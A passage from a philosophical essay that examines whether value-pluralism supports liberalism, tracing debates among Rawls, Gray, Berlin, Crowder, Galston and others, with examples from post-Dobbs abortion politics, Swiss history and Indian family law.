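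Rawls later said the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument. He did not know which argument about abortion was the most reasonable, or whether any single one was. He also accepted that Cardinal Joseph Bernardin had made a case against abortion in terms of public reason, by appealing to public peace, human rights and commonly accepted moral standards. In Rawls's view, if Catholics who argue this way lose the vote, they should accept the law as legitimate and not resist it by force, but they may keep trying to change it. This is a theory of how citizens should vote on abortion, and it does not depend on a court deciding for them.

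The Supreme Court's June 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* was a partial test of Gray's claim. The Court overruled *Roe* and returned the issue of abortion to the states. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after fifteen weeks. Chief Justice John Roberts proposed upholding that limit without deciding anything further, but no other justice joined him.

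The states did not converge on a compromise. By early 2026, thirteen of them banned abortion at nearly every stage of pregnancy, and four more banned it from about six weeks, before many women know they are pregnant. Others, such as Colorado and Oregon, set no limit. A few states chose something in between. In 2023, North Carolina's Republican legislators adopted a twelve-week limit, close to those in several European countries, but they passed it on a party-line vote over the governor's veto. Nebraska adopted the same limit that year. In 2024, Nebraska's voters added to the state constitution a ban on most abortions after the first three months, though legislators can still pass a stricter law.

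Direct votes provide better evidence for Gray. In August 2022, voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected by 59 to 41 per cent an amendment that would have removed protection for abortion from the state constitution. Voters approved a right to abortion in Ohio in 2023 and in Missouri in 2024, ending a nearly total ban there. Most such measures protect abortion until the fetus can survive outside the womb and allow limits after that. Once the question returned to politics, then, some voters chose a position that their legislators had refused to offer. But they wrote it into their constitutions as a right, which state judges would have to interpret. Missouri's legislature responded in 2025 by proposing an amendment to repeal the one voters had just approved.

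State courts therefore stayed at the centre of the conflict. In November 2025, three of the five justices on North Dakota's Supreme Court thought the state's ban was unconstitutional, but the ban took effect again because the state constitution requires four votes to strike down a law. Wyoming's Supreme Court struck down that state's bans in January 2026.

States have also come into conflict with one another. Louisiana indicted a New York doctor in 2025 for prescribing abortion pills to a Louisiana patient, and New York's governor refused to extradite her. This kind of difference is harder for states to live with than different tax laws, because officials in one state regard as murder what the other protects as medical care.

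This record supports Gray's claim that constitutional rights can block compromise, since before 2022 no American state could have enforced a twelve-week limit like those in many European countries. It doesn't support the stronger claim that legislatures will reach a settlement once judges leave the question to them. Gray could reply that both parties had already learned from fifty years of constitutional conflict to treat abortion as a question without a middle ground. That may be true, but legislatures were fighting over abortion before *Roe*. New York legalised it in 1970, and two years later its legislature voted to repeal the law, but the governor vetoed the repeal.

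Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Poland fits Gray's account. Its parliament passed a restrictive law in 1993 that many Poles called a compromise, and huge protests followed when the constitutional court tightened it in 2020. Canada fits less well. Its Supreme Court struck down the national abortion law in 1988 under the Charter that Gray admires, and Parliament failed to agree on a replacement, but nothing like the American conflict followed. In Germany, judges forced legislators towards a compromise. The constitutional court rejected liberal abortion laws in 1975 and 1993, and parliament then settled on a law under which abortion in the first twelve weeks remains unlawful, but nobody is punished if the woman has had counselling.

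France, one of Gray's own examples, wrote the freedom to have an abortion into its constitution in 2024, by 780 votes to 72. Parliament had legalised abortion nearly fifty years earlier, and most politicians no longer disputed it. A constitutional right may cause less conflict if it confirms a political settlement than if it replaces one. This claim is more modest than Gray's, but it fits the evidence better.

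### Loyalty and common culture

Gray also thinks Rawls misunderstands political loyalty. He argues that if the state must be neutral between ideas of the good life, it must withdraw legal support from any common culture, because every culture contains such ideas. Citizens are then supposed to be loyal only to principles of justice. Gray even says Rawls's theory forbids allegiance to a particular common culture.

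Rawls's theory is less severe than this. A government can choose a national language, teach the country's history and pay for museums without claiming that one religion or philosophy is true. Rawls also does not expect principles to sustain themselves. He says that citizens' allegiance to their political ideals is rooted in their comprehensive doctrines, religious and otherwise, and calls these doctrines the "vital social basis" of a democracy. But citizens who draw on different doctrines need not share a national culture, which Gray thinks a stable state usually needs.

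Gray's best argument is that principles do not favour one just country over another. Suppose a Norwegian cares only about just institutions, and Sweden's are as just as Norway's. Her principles give her no reason to feel more loyal to Norway. Rawls can say that she has a duty to support the just institutions that apply to her, and that Norway's apply to her because she lives there. This explains why she should pay her taxes in Norway, but hardly why she would risk her life to defend it against annexation by an equally just neighbour. Most people who would take that risk are attached to their country's language, landscape and history as well as its constitution.

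People's attachment to their institutions need not come from a culture older than politics. The Swiss have four national languages and fought a short civil war in 1847, largely between Protestant and Catholic cantons. Much of what they now share is political, including federalism, referendums and a long practice of neutrality. Switzerland supports Gray's claim that people become loyal to particular institutions with a particular history. It counts against his further claim that a stable political order rests on a pre-political common culture, unless he stretches "common culture" to include the results of living under the same institutions.

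Hampshire thought that Rawls asked for too much loyalty. In The New York Review of Books, he was alarmed by Rawls's statement that political values normally outweigh the values that conflict with them. It seemed to imply that a hermit or an artist who ignores politics has failed as a human being. Rawls meant only that private convictions should not normally override fair institutions. Even this could be a heavy demand. Rawls accepts that Quakers, who reject all war, may publicly oppose a war on religious grounds, but he expects them to treat a legitimate law as binding even if they regard it as deeply wrong. A pacifist might accept almost every other decision of a fair parliament and still reject such a law.

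### Does political liberalism depend on value-pluralism?

Rawls's term "reasonable pluralism" refers to reasonable disagreement, the fact that people tend to reach different conclusions about the good even when they reason well, whereas Berlin's value-pluralism is a theory of what is good. The shared word "pluralism" can make it sound as if Rawls and Berlin start from the same belief. Charles Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, finds the word misleading, though he does not think it confused Rawls himself.

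Young quotes Larmore's explanation of the difference. Pluralists agree that many ideals are independently valuable. A pluralist might think that both the monk and the soldier have chosen good lives, whereas the monk may think that only his own life serves the highest good. The monk and the pluralist therefore disagree about pluralism, and either could hold his view after careful thought. If the state bases its principles on value-pluralism, it takes the pluralist's side. Larmore concludes that such a liberalism would be "just another part of the problem" it was meant to solve.

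Rawls has a strong reply to Gray's claim that the truth of value-pluralism defeats all forms of traditional liberalism, including Rawls's. Rawls does not assume that values fit together in one correct ranking, so he has nothing to retract if they do not. He also does not need value-pluralism to be true. Even if one religion were right about everything, people would still disagree about which one it was and would need fair terms for living together.

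Gray can answer that he uses pluralism to explain why no philosopher can discover the single best set of liberties, and that citizens such as the monk and the soldier can accept a political bargain without being pluralists themselves. This is a fair defence of bargaining, but it makes pluralism less important in practice, because they need some other reason to accept the bargain, such as wanting peace.

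Larmore's own liberalism has a controversial premise too. Disagreement alone does not require anyone to be tolerant. A ruler might accept that reasonable people reject his religion and still impose it because he thinks their souls matter more than their consent. Larmore rules this out with a norm of equal respect, which he acknowledges is a moral commitment. The norm requires political principles that people can accept despite their different ideas of the good. Rawls likewise says that political liberalism does not engage with people who see politics as a struggle "to win the world for the whole truth".

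Gray would add that equal respect is one value among many and can conflict with others, such as loyalty to one's own people. He is right that liberals cannot derive it from disagreement alone. But a citizen can accept equal respect without deciding whether values are plural, and most people probably find it easier to believe than a theory of incommensurability.

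## Does value-pluralism give a reason to be liberal?

The monk and the soldier can have good reasons to live together peacefully whether or not values are plural, but a value-pluralist may still wonder whether her pluralism gives her a reason to be a liberal. Berlin thought that it did, but he withdrew his 1958 claim that pluralism entails a measure of negative liberty. He later told an interviewer, "I believe in both liberalism and pluralism, but they are not logically connected" (quoted in George Crowder, *After Berlin*, 2016).

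The later statement is safer, but it leaves a good deal open because one belief can support another without entailing it, as a forecast of rain supports taking an umbrella. Whether pluralism gives a reason to be liberal depends on which further premises would lead a pluralist to liberalism, and whether she could accept them without already being a liberal.

### Having to choose and being free to choose

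Berlin argues that when ultimate values conflict, people have to choose, and their choices settle what they will do and what sort of people they will be. They therefore care about these choices and usually want to make them for themselves. He adds that making them freely is central to being a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out these steps, notes that the last step comes from Berlin's moral individualism and does not strictly follow from pluralism.

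Having to choose does not by itself give a person the right to choose. Suppose a young woman has a place at a distant university and an offer of marriage at home, and cannot accept both. If neither life is better, somebody has to make a radical choice between them, but that could be her father. If he decides that she will marry, he has not picked the worse life for her, since neither is worse. Most liberals would say that he has wronged her anyway, because the decision was hers. Someone could accept everything Berlin says about conflicting values and still reject this belief about who has authority over a person's life.

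"Freedom to choose" can also mean two things. Late in life, Berlin distinguished "basic liberty", the capacity to choose at all, from political liberty, whether negative or positive. He thought nobody would be human without basic liberty. A prisoner whose interrogators offer to release him if he names his friends still has basic liberty, and he faces as painful a conflict of values as anyone. Facing that conflict shows that he can choose, but it does not show that anyone ought to release him.

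Berlin's better argument is that pluralism undermines the usual excuse for coercion. Rulers often force people to live in a certain way because they think those people would otherwise choose wrongly. But if two ways of life both serve genuine values, and neither is better, there is no wrong choice between them to prevent. A pluralist can therefore say that an official who closes a monastery because he thinks contemplation wastes a life is mistaken about value.

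This gives a pluralist a reason to object to some coercion, but its scope is limited. As the encyclopedia notes, preventing wrong choices is only one ground for interfering with people. The young woman's father may say that the family needs the alliance, and a government may close the monastery because it wants the land for a hospital. The argument also protects only choices between options that are unranked. If many hard choices have a better answer, as Walzer and Dworkin think, it protects fewer choices than Berlin supposed. Liberals usually want to protect bad choices as well, such as a talented musician's decision to give up music and watch television.

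Berlin also defended a minimum of liberty on grounds other than pluralism. He argued that, given human beings' mental and physical nature, depriving them of certain rights blocks aims and desires that are part of being human. This is an empirical version of the old idea of natural rights. If it is true, it supports a minimum of liberty even if all values are ultimately compatible.

### Crowder's first position and the reply

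In 1994 Crowder, an Australian political theorist, published an article arguing that pluralism does not support liberalism. Liberals put certain kinds of liberty and equality ahead of other goods. Socialists understand liberty and equality differently, and conservatives give more weight to authority and tradition. Crowder's objection is that if no ranking of ultimate values is correct in all cases, a pluralist seems to have no more reason to adopt the liberal ranking than the socialist or conservative one.

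Berlin and Williams replied in the same journal that year, denying that incommensurable values leave us without reasons in particular cases. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, illustrates the point with their example of justice and loyalty. Neither value always comes first, but a judge at a trial has good reason to put justice before loyalty, and a parent watching her child play football has good reason to put loyalty first.

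The reply defeats a simple version of Crowder's argument, in which pluralism makes every ranking as good as any other, but it does not yet show a good reason for the liberal ranking. The judge and the parent each have a role with a fairly clear purpose. Courts exist to do justice, so a judge who favours her friends is failing at her job. People disagree about the purpose of a state. Some think it exists to protect individuals, and others think it exists to preserve a nation or a faith. Their political disagreement is largely about which context a government is in.

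Crowder later accepted that context can give decisive reasons. He also changed his mind about liberalism, arguing in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) and several later works that pluralists have reason to be liberals.

### Are more values better than fewer?

One of Crowder's arguments develops a suggestion by Williams, who thought that a society built around a single value must neglect or suppress other genuine ones. If there are many genuine values, Crowder reasons, we should take all of them seriously and play one down only for a good reason. Every political system limits which values people can pursue, so he argues that pluralists should prefer the system that allows as wide a range as possible. He thinks a liberal system of individual rights has a strong claim to do this best.

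Moore, who posed the dilemma for Gray about the authority of the universal minimum, objects that this makes variety a supreme value. If we can rank any two value systems by which contains more genuine values, we have a single standard for settling conflicts between them, and pluralists deny that there is one. Three imaginary societies illustrate the problem.

| Society | Genuine values that people can pursue there |
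|---|---|
| An open port | Personal liberty, equality, learning, enterprise, artistic experiment |
| A censored city | Equality, learning, enterprise |
| A devout village | Piety, solidarity, reverence for ancestors |

If more values are always better, the port is better than the village by five to three. But the two have no values in common, and the count doesn't measure how much piety matters compared with artistic experiment. The village and the censored city tie, so the village would become better than the city if its people also took up courtesy. The example of Raz's sailor should make a pluralist doubt this kind of conclusion. The totals are also arbitrary, as Hart found with liberties, because we could divide piety into prayer, fasting and pilgrimage.

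Crowder can avoid counting values. The port has everything that the censored city has, plus personal liberty and artistic experiment. A pluralist can say that the port is better because these two things are good and losing them for nothing is bad, without treating variety as a value. This is a good reply to Moore because it compares societies only when one has all the values of the other, which means that it doesn't rank the port against the village.

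Most real disputes, however, are more like the one between the port and the village. The rulers of the censored city would presumably say that censorship protects something, such as public order or respect for religion. If they are right, their city has a value that the port lacks and is no longer clearly worse. The reply therefore supports liberals against restrictions that are pointless or whose supposed benefits do not exist, and these are common enough to matter. But where a restriction protects a genuine good, Crowder needs a reason to think that the range of values people lose is more important than what they keep.

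He claims that liberal pluralists will emphasise variety enough to shape the character of their society. He does not claim that variety always outweighs other values, which he says would itself be a monist view. Moore could fairly ask how much emphasis that is. If variety is one consideration among others, a devout society may give it some weight and still decide against liberalism.

The argument from variety can even count against a liberal world. A world with liberal, Confucian and Islamic societies may contain more genuine values than one in which every society is liberal. A liberal can answer that each person has to live in a particular society, and someone who wants to leave the village's religion gains little from a port on another continent. This answer is convincing, but it depends on caring about the range of lives open to each individual rather than the range of values in the world.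 Berlin's argument from choice depended on a similar premise.

Crowder's second argument is from autonomy. People in a pluralist society have to decide between incommensurable goods, and he thinks no tradition is an adequate guide, because every tradition ranks values in ways that people can reasonably contest. The usual ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, fail for the same reason. People therefore cope best if they can think critically and flexibly for themselves. They are unlikely to develop this ability without education and other help from a liberal state, so pluralists have reason to want such a state.

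Crowder's argument for autonomy depends on how far reason can settle conflicts between values. On Gray's starkest view, reasons do not decide a radical choice, so it is hard to see why critical reflection should help. A woman who follows her grandmother's customs would do no worse than one who spends a year thinking. On the view that Berlin and Williams defend, circumstances often favour one option, and someone who cannot step back from custom may miss this. Crowder's argument therefore needs this more moderate pluralism. Even then, it shows only that autonomy is useful for making certain decisions, not that a state should promote it when doing so weakens customs people value.

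### Galston's expressive liberty

William Galston, an American political theorist, also thinks that pluralism supports liberalism, but he distrusts the emphasis on autonomy. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he bases his case on expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's own idea of what makes life worth living. People with this freedom may choose unreflective lives. A nun who has promised obedience has expressive liberty if the promise reflects her deepest beliefs and nobody stops her from keeping it. Galston thinks that people have a powerful reason to decide for themselves how to rank conflicting goods, so a state should let them do so, provided they respect one another's basic civil liberties.

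Galston and Crowder would treat some religious communities differently. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, when most were about fourteen, although the state required them to attend until sixteen. The parents thought high school would draw their children away from a simple life of farming and worship. Galston defends the decision because the law would have made it much harder for the Amish to live by their beliefs. Crowder's argument supports the opposite conclusion, since the children might need those two years to learn to think critically about the life their parents had chosen. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court should have asked what the children themselves wanted.

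Crowder describes the difference as one between a "Reformation" liberalism, which limits conflict between groups by tolerating them, and an "Enlightenment" liberalism, which puts personal autonomy first. Two careful writers who start from value-pluralism and reach opposite conclusions about Amish schools probably disagree because of something else they believe.

Moore objects that Galston's argument assumes the priority of expressive liberty when it should prove it. Expressive liberty is a genuine good, but so are social harmony, obedience to God and the survival of a culture. If pluralism is true, a society may rank one of these above expressive liberty. To reach liberalism, Galston has to say that expressive liberty should normally prevail, which is close to what liberals already believe and their opponents deny.

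Galston's best reply is that he needs only a presumption against restricting expressive liberty. Anyone who restricts it must give a good reason, but expressive liberty need not outweigh everything else. Pluralism then removes one popular reason, that the restricted way of life is inferior to the ruler's own. Relying on a presumption makes Galston's argument more modest and more plausible, but also very like Berlin's argument about excuses for coercion. It has the same limits, because a ruler may admit that the Amish live good lives and still want every citizen to share a common education.

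The presumption also needs a defence. A traditionalist might say that the person who departs from a custom, not the community that enforces it, should have to justify himself. Galston can answer that forcing someone to live against his deepest beliefs does him serious harm, while a community can usually survive a few dissenters. I think this answer would persuade many people who are not yet liberals. But it has little to do with pluralism. Even if monism were true and the monk's life were best, a soldier whom the state forced into a monastery would still spend his days on prayers he did not believe in. Expressive liberty would matter to him just as much as if values were plural.

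### Rights above other values

Jonathan Riley tries to remove the difficulty by reinterpreting Berlin. In *Interpreting Berlin's Liberalism* (2001), he argues that Berlin never denied that reason can rank some values. On this reading, reason can place a core of equal rights above other values, and conflicts that reason cannot settle arise only among the options that respect those rights. Berlin could then consistently be both a liberal and a pluralist.

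Berlin gives some support for this in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he writes that "no power, but only rights, can be regarded as absolute". The position is also coherent, for the same reason that Gray's universal minimum can be: a ranking may be firm in some places and incomplete in others.

Ella Myers, in *From Pluralism to Liberalism* (2010), objects to readings that defend Berlin by attributing absolutes to him. For much of his career, Berlin warned against principles that settle conflicts of value in advance. If a fixed set of rights always prevails, then at least some of the most important conflicts in politics are already settled, and his pluralism applies only to the rest. Myers has a point about the spirit of Berlin's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was thoroughly opposed to absolutes, but thought that certain actions, such as manipulating and humiliating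 people, were unacceptable except in the most drastic situations. Because they allow that exception, these prohibitions are very strong but not quite absolute.

The exact strength of the rights may matter less than what they cover. In later work, Riley says that every decent society must protect certain basic interests except in emergencies. He calls such a society minimally liberal, though it need not be a democracy. Crowder replies that non-liberal societies could also respect the rights Riley lists, which include freedom from slavery and from arbitrary killing. Any value common to all times and places will be too general to give a reason to prefer liberalism in particular. Crowder also notes that Riley has more recently claimed only that these rights mark out human decency.

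If Riley's core is short, Gray can accept it, since it resembles his own minimum. If it includes freedom of speech and an equal right to choose one's religion, it is distinctively liberal, but Riley then has to show why reason requires putting these freedoms above a society's wish to keep its faith. An accurate reading of Berlin could establish that he believed this, but not whether he was right.

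### Are pluralists simply more likely to be liberals?

A looser connection between pluralism and liberalism would not need absolute rights. In a late interview, Berlin suggested that the link might be psychological, in that people who accept pluralism tend to become tolerant and to value individual liberty. Walzer similarly found in Berlin's pluralism a receptivity, generosity and scepticism that are perhaps not liberal values themselves, but make a person likely to accept liberal values. It is hard to imagine that someone who sees real worth in both the hero's life and the monk's would want to persecute the monk.

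Crowder objects that many pluralists, including Gray, are not disposed to accept liberalism as a general political position. Another example is the philosopher John Kekes, who argues from pluralism to conservatism because he thinks that a liberal who always puts freedom first is no longer a pluralist. A few exceptions would not disprove a tendency, and nobody seems to have measured how common these attitudes are among pluralists. But even a strong tendency would only describe how pluralists think, and would not give an undecided pluralist a reason to be liberal.

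Kekes is right that a pluralist cannot put freedom first in every case, but few liberals do so, and Berlin did not. The same reply applies to Gray's claim, as Crowder summarises it, that pluralism contradicts liberalism. Pluralism contradicts the view that the liberal ranking of values is correct for every society, but a pluralist can consistently choose to live under liberal institutions or believe that they are best for a particular country.

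### Does modern life make the difference?

If context can justify a ranking, the most promising context for liberals may be historical. In his later political writings, Williams argued that every political system makes sense only in certain historical conditions. Following Max Weber and Jürgen Habermas, he described the conditions of modernity, in which societies have large bureaucracies, people see themselves more as individuals, and governments can no longer rely on religious tradition for their authority. Williams thought that only a liberal state is legitimate in these conditions, so he did not have to call a medieval king illegitimate for failing to hold elections.

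Crowder finds the idea promising but incomplete, because Williams never explained in detail why modernity should require liberalism. China and other countries have developed modern economies and bureaucracies without liberal politics. Crowder tries to supply the missing explanation by drawing on the political scientist Christian Welzel, who argues in *Freedom Rising* (2013) that industry and science made freedom more valuable. People who can easily meet their material needs start to care more about freedom than security, and more about creativity than discipline. On this theory, illiberal capitalism is a stage that countries pass through as they become richer and their citizens want more freedom.

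The record in East Asia is mixed. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly under authoritarian governments and became democracies from the late 1980s. Singapore is richer than either, but one party has governed it since 1959. It holds elections but tightly restricts protest and the press. Welzel's supporters can say that Singapore is taking longer, but they need to say how long a delay would count against the theory.

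People can also come to want freedom more without freedom being worth more. If surveys showed that rich societies were coming to prize luxury over kindness, nobody would conclude that kindness had become less valuable. But part of Welzel's argument is about the value of freedom, not just people's opinion of it. Wealth and education increase what people can do with their freedom. Freedom to choose a career does little for someone who can only farm the family's land, and much more for someone who could be a nurse, a welder or a translator. This is a good reason to think that some liberties matter more in modern conditions. It applies less well to others, such as a free press, which may matter most to poor people because it can help protect them from famine.

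According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crowder now holds that pluralism justifies liberalism only in the historical conditions of modernity. He took this view in a 2019 book and repeated it in 2025 in *Isaiah Berlin in the Twenty-First Century*, which revises and extends Berlin's ideas into a liberal pluralism for present-day problems. He has thus given up the strongest claim in dispute, that anyone who accepts pluralism has reason to be a liberal, wherever and whenever she lives.

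This brings Crowder surprisingly close to the historical defence of liberal civil society that Gray offered in *Post-Liberalism* and soon withdrew. Crowder relies more on variety and autonomy than Gray did in 1993, but both make the case for liberalism depend on facts about modern societies. The dispute between Crowder and the later Gray is therefore partly empirical. Gray will look right if Singapore's citizens go on living as well as Norway's for another century, and Crowder will look right if they come to find their restrictions intolerable.

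Crowder thinks the arguments work best together. Universal values give a general account of what is good for people, modernity explains why individual liberty has become so important, and reflection on pluralism supports variety and autonomy. The combination is stronger than any of the arguments alone. Pluralism would give someone who lives in a modern society and already thinks that each person's life matters another reason to be liberal, because it removes a common excuse for coercion and draws attention to what people may lose when they are restricted. But a person who thinks the community's life matters more could accept both pluralism and modernity without being persuaded.

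### Gray's answer

Gray starts from the claim that some genuine goods survive only in non-liberal societies. If he is right, a society that becomes liberal gains some goods and loses others, and where these are incommensurable, nobody can say that it has improved overall. Value-pluralism therefore cannot give every society a reason to be liberal.

Liberals may reply that their societies already have room for the goods Gray has in mind, pointing to monasteries in France and Amish farms in Pennsylvania. This covers many examples but probably not all of them. In a village where everyone shares a religion and nobody has seriously considered another, people take faith for granted. A devout family in Oslo can say the same prayers, but their children know from an early age that most of their classmates do not pray and that they could stop too. Faith that survives this may be more sincere, but it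 lacks the village's unselfconscious belonging, which a law protecting religious freedom can't restore.

It is less clear that the loss has the significance Gray gives it. The village could keep its faith in that form only by keeping out other ideas, which harms anyone who would have been happier with them. A pluralist can accept that both the loss and the harm are real and decline to rank the two societies overall. That would be enough for Gray's conclusion, but it would not show that the village may punish a daughter who wants to leave, since two societies can be unranked even though one of them does something plainly wrong.

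Gray thinks liberals' history makes them prefer their own way of life, even if pluralism does not. They have inherited liberal institutions and culture, and have become people who live by them. Someone brought up in another tradition would have other loyalties, and no neutral argument would show that she was mistaken. Gray does not think this gives liberals a reason to abandon their way of life. People likewise keep speaking their own language, though they seldom believe it is better than all others.

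The comparison with language is helpful up to a point. Being attached to something can give a person a reason to protect it, even if it is no better than what other people have. A father does not need to think his children are the best in the world to look after them. Likewise, a liberal can defend her country's freedoms because they are her country's, without believing that everyone should adopt them. Being born into that way of life explains how she became attached to it, but is not itself her reason for defending it.

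It is her reason, however, and her neighbour may not share it.

### What can a liberal say to a fellow citizen?

Suppose a man in the Netherlands wants the state to punish blasphemy. He was born there and speaks Dutch, and he thinks his country took a wrong turn when it became so permissive. Telling him that free speech is part of the Dutch way of life will not persuade him, because he already knows that and would like to change it. He is as much an heir to Dutch history as the liberal is, and he can point out that the Netherlands had a law against blasphemy until 2014.

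Crowder objects to Gray on similar grounds. If liberal rights are defensible only where the culture already endorses them, he says, then we can sensibly argue for human rights only in the places that need the argument least. This is perhaps a little unfair, since Gray's universal minimum applies in every culture and rules out slavery and persecution. But the minimum doesn't settle whether a state may fine people for blasphemy. In cases like that, Gray's liberal has to rely on history, which usually contains support for both sides.

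Switzerland offers an example of how such material can be used. Swiss women gained the vote in national elections only in 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men continued to vote on local matters in an open-air assembly without them, and in April 1990 they decided again to keep women out. Later that year, the federal court ruled that the canton had to admit women. Both sides could make their case without a universal theory, the men by appealing to centuries of local custom and the women by appealing to another part of Swiss practice, a guarantee of equality between men and women that voters had added to the federal constitution in 1981.

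So appeals to a particular history can be real arguments, and people who share a country can often find something in its past that matters to them both. But someone still has to decide which part of the past to follow. The women of Appenzell had the better case, and most people would say this was because excluding them was unfair, not because the constitutional article was more Swiss than the assembly. Gray says that every society has conflicts in which tradition gives no guidance. If he is right, a liberal who can appeal only to tradition will have no argument in the disputes where she most needs one.

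Gray's liberal has other arguments to offer the man who wants a blasphemy law. She can point out that a law punishing insults to his religion might later punish his own sermons about someone else's. She can appeal to peace, which Gray makes the basis of his later theory of modus vivendi. She can say that prison is a cruel punishment for a joke, and that cruelty is bad for anybody. These are good arguments and may well persuade him, but none requires him to believe that values are plural. The appeal to cruelty does not depend on Dutch history either.

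Religious citizens raise the opposite problem for Crowder, because many of them think pluralism is false. Henry Hardy, Berlin's editor, argues that the great monotheistic religions are inherently monist and that pluralists should reject them intellectually. Crowder is more conciliatory in his 2025 book, where he defends an "interfaith" outlook in which believers accept that other religions exist and find genuine value in other ways of life.

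Steven Smith, in the Dublin Review of Books' *Isaiah Berlin’s legacy* (2026), thinks this is both too much and too little to ask. It is too much because people may find some ways of life repugnant. He wonders whether a person who abstains from sex for religious reasons must find value in the life of a libertine. It is too little because it weakens the priority of faith on which religious belief depends. Smith prefers to treat pluralism as a "second order" belief, a belief about the place of beliefs. It would be a framework in which conflicting views could coexist, with room for people who are not pluralists.

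Smith's proposal is easier for a believer to accept, but a liberal who offers it is no longer using value-pluralism as a reason to be liberal. Its framework would let the monk live beside people who disagree with him without having to accept value-pluralism himself, and it looks much more like Rawls's political liberalism.

Crowder's proposal at least stays with the pluralist claim, and it may be less demanding than Smith suggests. A Catholic can admire a Buddhist's compassion without sharing the Buddhist's beliefs, and need not admire a libertine at all, since pluralists do not think that every way of life is good. Many believers already think this way, but they are seldom the ones who want to use the state against other people's religions. Someone who wants a blasphemy law is more likely to see no value in what the blasphemer is doing, and Crowder would first have to persuade him that it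 has some.

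## Why did Gray give up agonistic liberalism for modus vivendi?

In the mid-1990s Gray turned from asking what a liberal could still believe to asking on what terms people with different ways of life could live together. He had come to see this as the central problem of politics. A man who wants a blasphemy law and a neighbour who mocks his religion, for example, have to share a country, whatever either of them thinks about pluralism. Gray calls the terms on which they can live together a modus vivendi, a phrase diplomats use for a provisional agreement between states.

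Gray changed his position within a single book. The essay on agonistic liberalism is the sixth chapter of *Enlightenment's Wake*, and in its last pages he already places liberal societies within a wider rivalry that he calls agonistic pluralism. He draws the political conclusion in the eighth and ninth chapters, where he describes his theory as "pluralist rather than liberal", though he can still support liberal institutions where they suit a country's circumstances.

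Gray also changes his account of the view he is abandoning. In the sixth chapter, he presents agonistic liberalism as making no universal claim on reason, but in the ninth he says it tries to show that liberal life has "a superior claim on reason" because it has room for many values. He finds this mistake in Berlin, Raz and his own *Post-Liberalism*. Someone persuaded by the sixth chapter could fairly reply that she had only ever thought of liberal life as her own, not as superior.

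Gray had a better reason to give up agonistic liberalism, which relied on citizens' loyalty to a common culture, usually a national one. He had argued that no liberal state is stable without it, but he also thought that most countries now contain several cultures. Citizens who have no common culture cannot be loyal to one, so they need institutions that can keep the peace without it. By 2000 Gray was writing that people can live together peacefully without common values, provided they have common institutions. This nearly reverses his earlier claim that political order rests on a culture older than politics.

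### Rights for communities

Gray's first proposal, in the ninth chapter, was legal pluralism, in which communities within one state live partly under their own laws. He argues, on Hobbesian grounds, that it can prevent fighting and, following Herder, that people want their laws to reflect their culture. If a country has only one legal system, a minority can get such laws only by seceding, which is usually impossible where peoples live in the same towns.

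One of his examples is India, where Hindus and Muslims have different family laws. India also shows what can go wrong. In 1985 its Supreme Court ordered the former husband of Shah Bano, a divorced Muslim woman in her seventies, to go on supporting her. Muslim organisations protested that the court was interfering with their law, and in 1986 parliament passed an act that seemed to limit such support to about three months. The government had made peace with a community's leaders at the expense of some of its members. (In 2001 the court interpreted the act in a way that restored much of the protection.)

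Gray hopes that a liberal society can survive on terms of peace that different groups accept for practical reasons. Prospect's *What is a liberal society* asks whether this hope can be sustained if his scepticism is justified. Suppose a sect will keep the peace only if it may refuse to educate its girls. A liberal then has to decide whether to accept the condition. Gray could reply that the universal minimum protects the girls, but this is not obvious, since people in many societies lived worthwhile lives without schooling. He could argue more convincingly that a girl in a modern city needs to be able to read to have a decent life there.

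Gray never wanted legal pluralism everywhere. In the ninth chapter he says liberal civil society is the only real option for the United States, where people's cultural traditions are thoroughly mixed, and that it suits France and Australia too. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* he pays more attention to people who belong to several communities at once. The New York Review of Books describes his example of a man who thinks of himself as a Western European, with a professor's tastes and a Jewish grandmother, until his neighbours decide he is "really" a Bosnian Muslim. A law that gave rights mainly to communities would have to assign this man to one of them.

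### The two faces of liberalism

*Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) presents modus vivendi as an old part of the liberal tradition. Gray argues that liberals have always had two incompatible ideas of toleration. Some have hoped that free people would come to agree on the best way of life, and looked for the one regime that is right for everyone. Others have looked for terms of peace between ways of life, which many kinds of regime might provide. In a passage quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Jake Gray on the Two Faces of Liberalism*, he names Locke and Kant as examples of the first approach, and Hobbes and Hume as examples of the second.

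A ruler might let a religious minority worship for one of two reasons. He may expect its members to give up their errors sooner if nobody forces them, or he may think that their way of life is good and that suppressing it would start a war. If the minority never changes, a ruler who hoped for agreement will be disappointed, whereas Gray thinks we should welcome this.

Rawls does not fit easily on either side of Gray's division, since he gave up the hope of agreement about the best life. Rossi finds it strikingly odd that Gray classes liberals who want the state to be neutral with liberals who want it to promote autonomy. He attributes this to Gray's view that every theory of rights favours some human interests over others, so that even a neutral theory indirectly promotes a view of the good life. But favouring some interests is very different from prescribing a whole way of life, and Gray's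 division hides the difference.

The book is also more cheerful than the 1995 essay, which ended with Antigone and Creon. Gray now says the choice between good lives need not be tragic. Nobody could live as both a stock-market trader and a contemplative monk, but traders and monks need not be enemies.

Communities usually fight when they want the same thing, such as a piece of land or control of the schools. Gray recognises this when he discusses Israel and Ulster, where both sides may appeal to the same principles of justice and reach opposite conclusions. The demands of justice can also conflict with one another. If a government returns land to a people who lost it unjustly, it may wrong the families who have since worked it for generations. Gray infers that a theory of justice cannot provide the terms of peace, because its principles would lead to the same disputes.

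Markets are Gray's best example of institutions that people can share without sharing values. A strict vegetarian can sell cloth to a butcher, and neither has to approve of the other's life. Schools and criminal law are harder to share in this way, because the community has to adopt one rule or decide who is exempt from it.

### What Gray takes from Hobbes

Gray recommends that we "step back from Kant to Hobbes", in a line Bacon quotes from the book. He takes from Hobbes the idea that the purpose of politics is to avoid war, which a state can do without knowing which religion is true or how people ought to live. Hobbes thought the state could often leave such questions open. The New York Review of Books quotes him approving of letting Christians follow whichever teacher they like best, if they can do so "without Contention".

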